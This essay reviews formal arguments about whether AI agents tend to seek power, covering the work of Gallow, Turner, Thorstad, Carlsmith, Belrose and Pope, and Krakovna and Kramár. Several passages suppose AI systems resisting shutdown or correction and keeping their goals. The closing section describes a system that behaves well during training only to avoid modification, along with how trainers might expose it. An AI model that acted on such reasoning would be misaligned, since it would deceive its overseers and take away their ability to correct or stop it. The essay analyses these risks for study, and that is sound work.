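Gallow asks how much we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He assigns a random number to each possible way the world could go, representing how much she wants it. The numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to be above or below the same average. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value for her.

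Gallow proves that an agent with random desires who faces a single choice between any two acts is equally likely to prefer either. For example, she would prefer conquering the world to dancing the Macarena exactly half of the time. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An act with many possible outcomes has an expected value close to the average, since good and bad outcomes partly cancel out, so it is less often the best or the worst option.

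When one choice leads to another, Sia tends to keep her options open. In one of Gallow's examples, she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes that she values independently, she waits on the first day nine times out of ten, because the first prize is her favourite only one time in ten. The same reasoning gives the 75% in the tree example, which has fewer possible outcomes.

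Keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing gives her more possible futures to choose from, so she will often play. A bias towards having choices is therefore different from a bias towards self-preservation, though Bostrom's list might lead one to expect both.

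Gallow does find some support for another item on that list, keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first. She has two possible outcomes if she keeps her desires and one if she changes them. If she values the three outcomes independently, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

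A tendency toward an act can also be real without making that act likely. Suppose the start of the tree has ten doors, one leading to the junction and its three exits, and the other nine leading to one end state each. With 12 end states in total, going to the junction is optimal for 25% of rewards, and each of the other doors is optimal for about 8%. The junction is optimal three times as often as any other door, but the system will probably go through one of the other nine.

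### From "most rewards" to "probably"

The percentages so far assume that every reward function is equally likely, which is not true of any real system. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the general form of the argument from counting to probability. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

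Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which a count of rewards leaves out. Suppose the trainers want the system to prefer A, which is reached by going left, and succeed with nine systems in ten, while the tenth gets random rewards. Going right is optimal for 75% of all rewards, but only 7.5% of the trained systems will go right. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers that the theorems don't prove.

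Thorstad objects that swapping an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get someone who would rob her, but that doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange his values so that they favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of an intelligent system that can learn values and has had reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

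The count also depends on how we divide up the world. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the system does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that going there is optimal for most rewards. In the tree, we can replace A with nine empty rooms behind the left turn. If each room gets its own random reward, going left is optimal for 75% of rewards (nine in 12) instead of 25%.

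Either most agents really would choose the empty rooms, which gives us an easy way to keep them out of trouble, or they would see that the rooms are all alike, and the number of states isn't a reliable guide to what they will do. A defender of the theorems can reply that we should count only differences that matter to the agent, so that nine identical rooms count as one. This seems right, and it brings the figure for going left back down to 25%. But it requires us to know something about what the agent cares about, and counting states was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

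### The argument about scheming

The most heated dispute about counting arguments concerns *scheming*, where an AI system behaves well in training to gain power later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith has set out an argument that schemers might be common because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whereas a system that isn't a schemer must have benign motives. On this argument, there are more possible schemers, so training seems more likely to produce one.

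Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main objection is that similar reasoning makes false predictions about neural networks. Suppose a network learns to label ten pictures as cats or dogs and then has to label ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to label the new pictures, and only one gets them all right. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would do no better than flipping a coin. Networks usually do much better, because training favours some solutions over others.

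This is a strong objection to giving every goal equal weight. But it doesn't show that training favours benign goals, since training might also favour solutions that make a system seek power. In Carlsmith's looser version of the argument, many kinds of scheming goal would do well in training, so we should take the possibility of scheming seriously unless we know why training would avoid them all. That version doesn't give a probability, and how worrying it is depends on what we know about training.

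Turner's view has also changed. In his 2022 dissertation, he wrote that his theorems suggested an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. He later criticized counting arguments for scheming.

### Systems that people can steer

Turner's theorems originally covered only optimal policies, which real systems rarely follow. He and Prasad Tadepalli later extended them to any decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning that changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

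Let θ be the parameter and f(X | θ) the probability that the procedure leads to one of the outcomes in X. If some θ makes left more likely than right, there must be a rearranged version, θ′, that does the opposite:

f(A | θ) > f(B, C or D | θ) implies f(A | θ′) < f(B, C or D | θ′)

As in the original symmetry argument, different settings of θ must have different partners, so the settings that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right. If A can swap places with each of B, C and D, and the three swaps never lead to the same setting, at least three times as many settings favour right as favour left.

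The result can apply even to a procedure that chooses badly. A system that always picks the end state with the *lowest* reward also goes right for 75% of rewards, because A is the worst of the four for only a quarter of them. But a system that goes left whatever its reward isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

This is a better argument for worrying about trained systems than the original theorems, because useful training processes are often retargetable, as Turner points out. A training method that can teach a robot only one task isn't very useful.

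However, the result is still about the share of settings. In a forum discussion of these theorems, Elstner and another commenter agree that Turner's work describes what happens when we select from a collection of agents, which is weaker than claiming that a particular agent will seek power. Trainers don't choose settings at random, and if they can steer a system towards B, C or D, they can also steer it towards A. The outcome therefore depends on how accurately they can steer.

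### Goals that fit the training

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider all the goals that are consistent with the rewards a system received in training, and assume that it has learned one of them. They then show that, under certain conditions, the system is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation.

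These *training-compatible goals* are a version of the compatible reward set, with the training run as the observation. For example, in the tree, let A be the off state again, and suppose only button 1 works during training, so the system can reach only A or B. The trainers teach it to go to A. Then someone repairs the other two buttons.

All the goals that fit the training rank A above B, but they say nothing about C and D. If each is equally likely, A is still the best end state for half of them. So a system that switched itself off every time in training has a 50% chance of refusing once the buttons work. In general, if m exits worked in training and k more open later, the share of goals that still favour A is

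(m + 1) / (m + 1 + k)

| Exits that worked in training | New exits | Goals that still favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 8 | 20% |
| 1 | 98 | 2% |
| 9 | 2 | 83% |
| 99 | 2 | 98% |

People who expect training to fail can point to the third row, where the system has seen almost none of the options it will eventually have, while optimists can point to the last row, where it has turned down nearly all of them. The figures again assume that all compatible goals are equally likely, but the comparison shows that the two sides disagree about how much of the environment a powerful system will later face is covered by its training.

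Thorstad argues that learned goals go wrong less often as systems become more capable and see a wider range of situations. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it later kept collecting keys while ignoring the chests. When Thorstad suggested this strategy to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, it rejected it because the game gave points for chests, not keys.

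The answer shows that the model understood the game, but not what it would do while playing. Turner had already written in his dissertation that an AI might well know what people wanted and still not do it. Arghal and colleagues also tested a language model with keys, and it sometimes picked up keys that opened nothing. Thorstad could fairly reply that picking up a few useless keys is far from disempowering humanity. But this behavior suggests that we should test what models do rather than ask them what they would do.

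### Different motives, same reward

Even perfect behaviour in training can come from very different goals. Suppose the trainers reward a system only when it ends at C, and three systems learn to go there every time. The first system's goal is to reach C. The second's goal is to get the reward, and it would go wherever it could get it. The third's goal is to reach B, but it has worked out that the trainers will modify any system that doesn't go to C, so it goes to C until training ends.

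All three systems earn the maximum reward on every run, so training on that reward does not favour one over another. The trainers can predict what each system will do on the next training run without knowing its motive. If training then ends and a fault in the equipment moves the reward to D, the systems will go to C, D and B respectively.

Training excludes some motives. If the junction has a "wait" button, a system that likes having options for their own sake will stay there and earn nothing, and training will change it. Training may also favour one of the three systems for other reasons, such as its motive being simpler to learn, but the trainers can't tell that from the reward.

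The trainers could try moving the reward to D during training. The system that wants C would keep going to C at first, which would reveal its goal. But the system that wants reward would go to D, and so would the system that wants B, since the latter is still trying to avoid modification. To separate those two, the trainers would have to put the reward back at C and convince the systems that training was over. The system that wants reward would then go to C, and the system that wants B would go to B.
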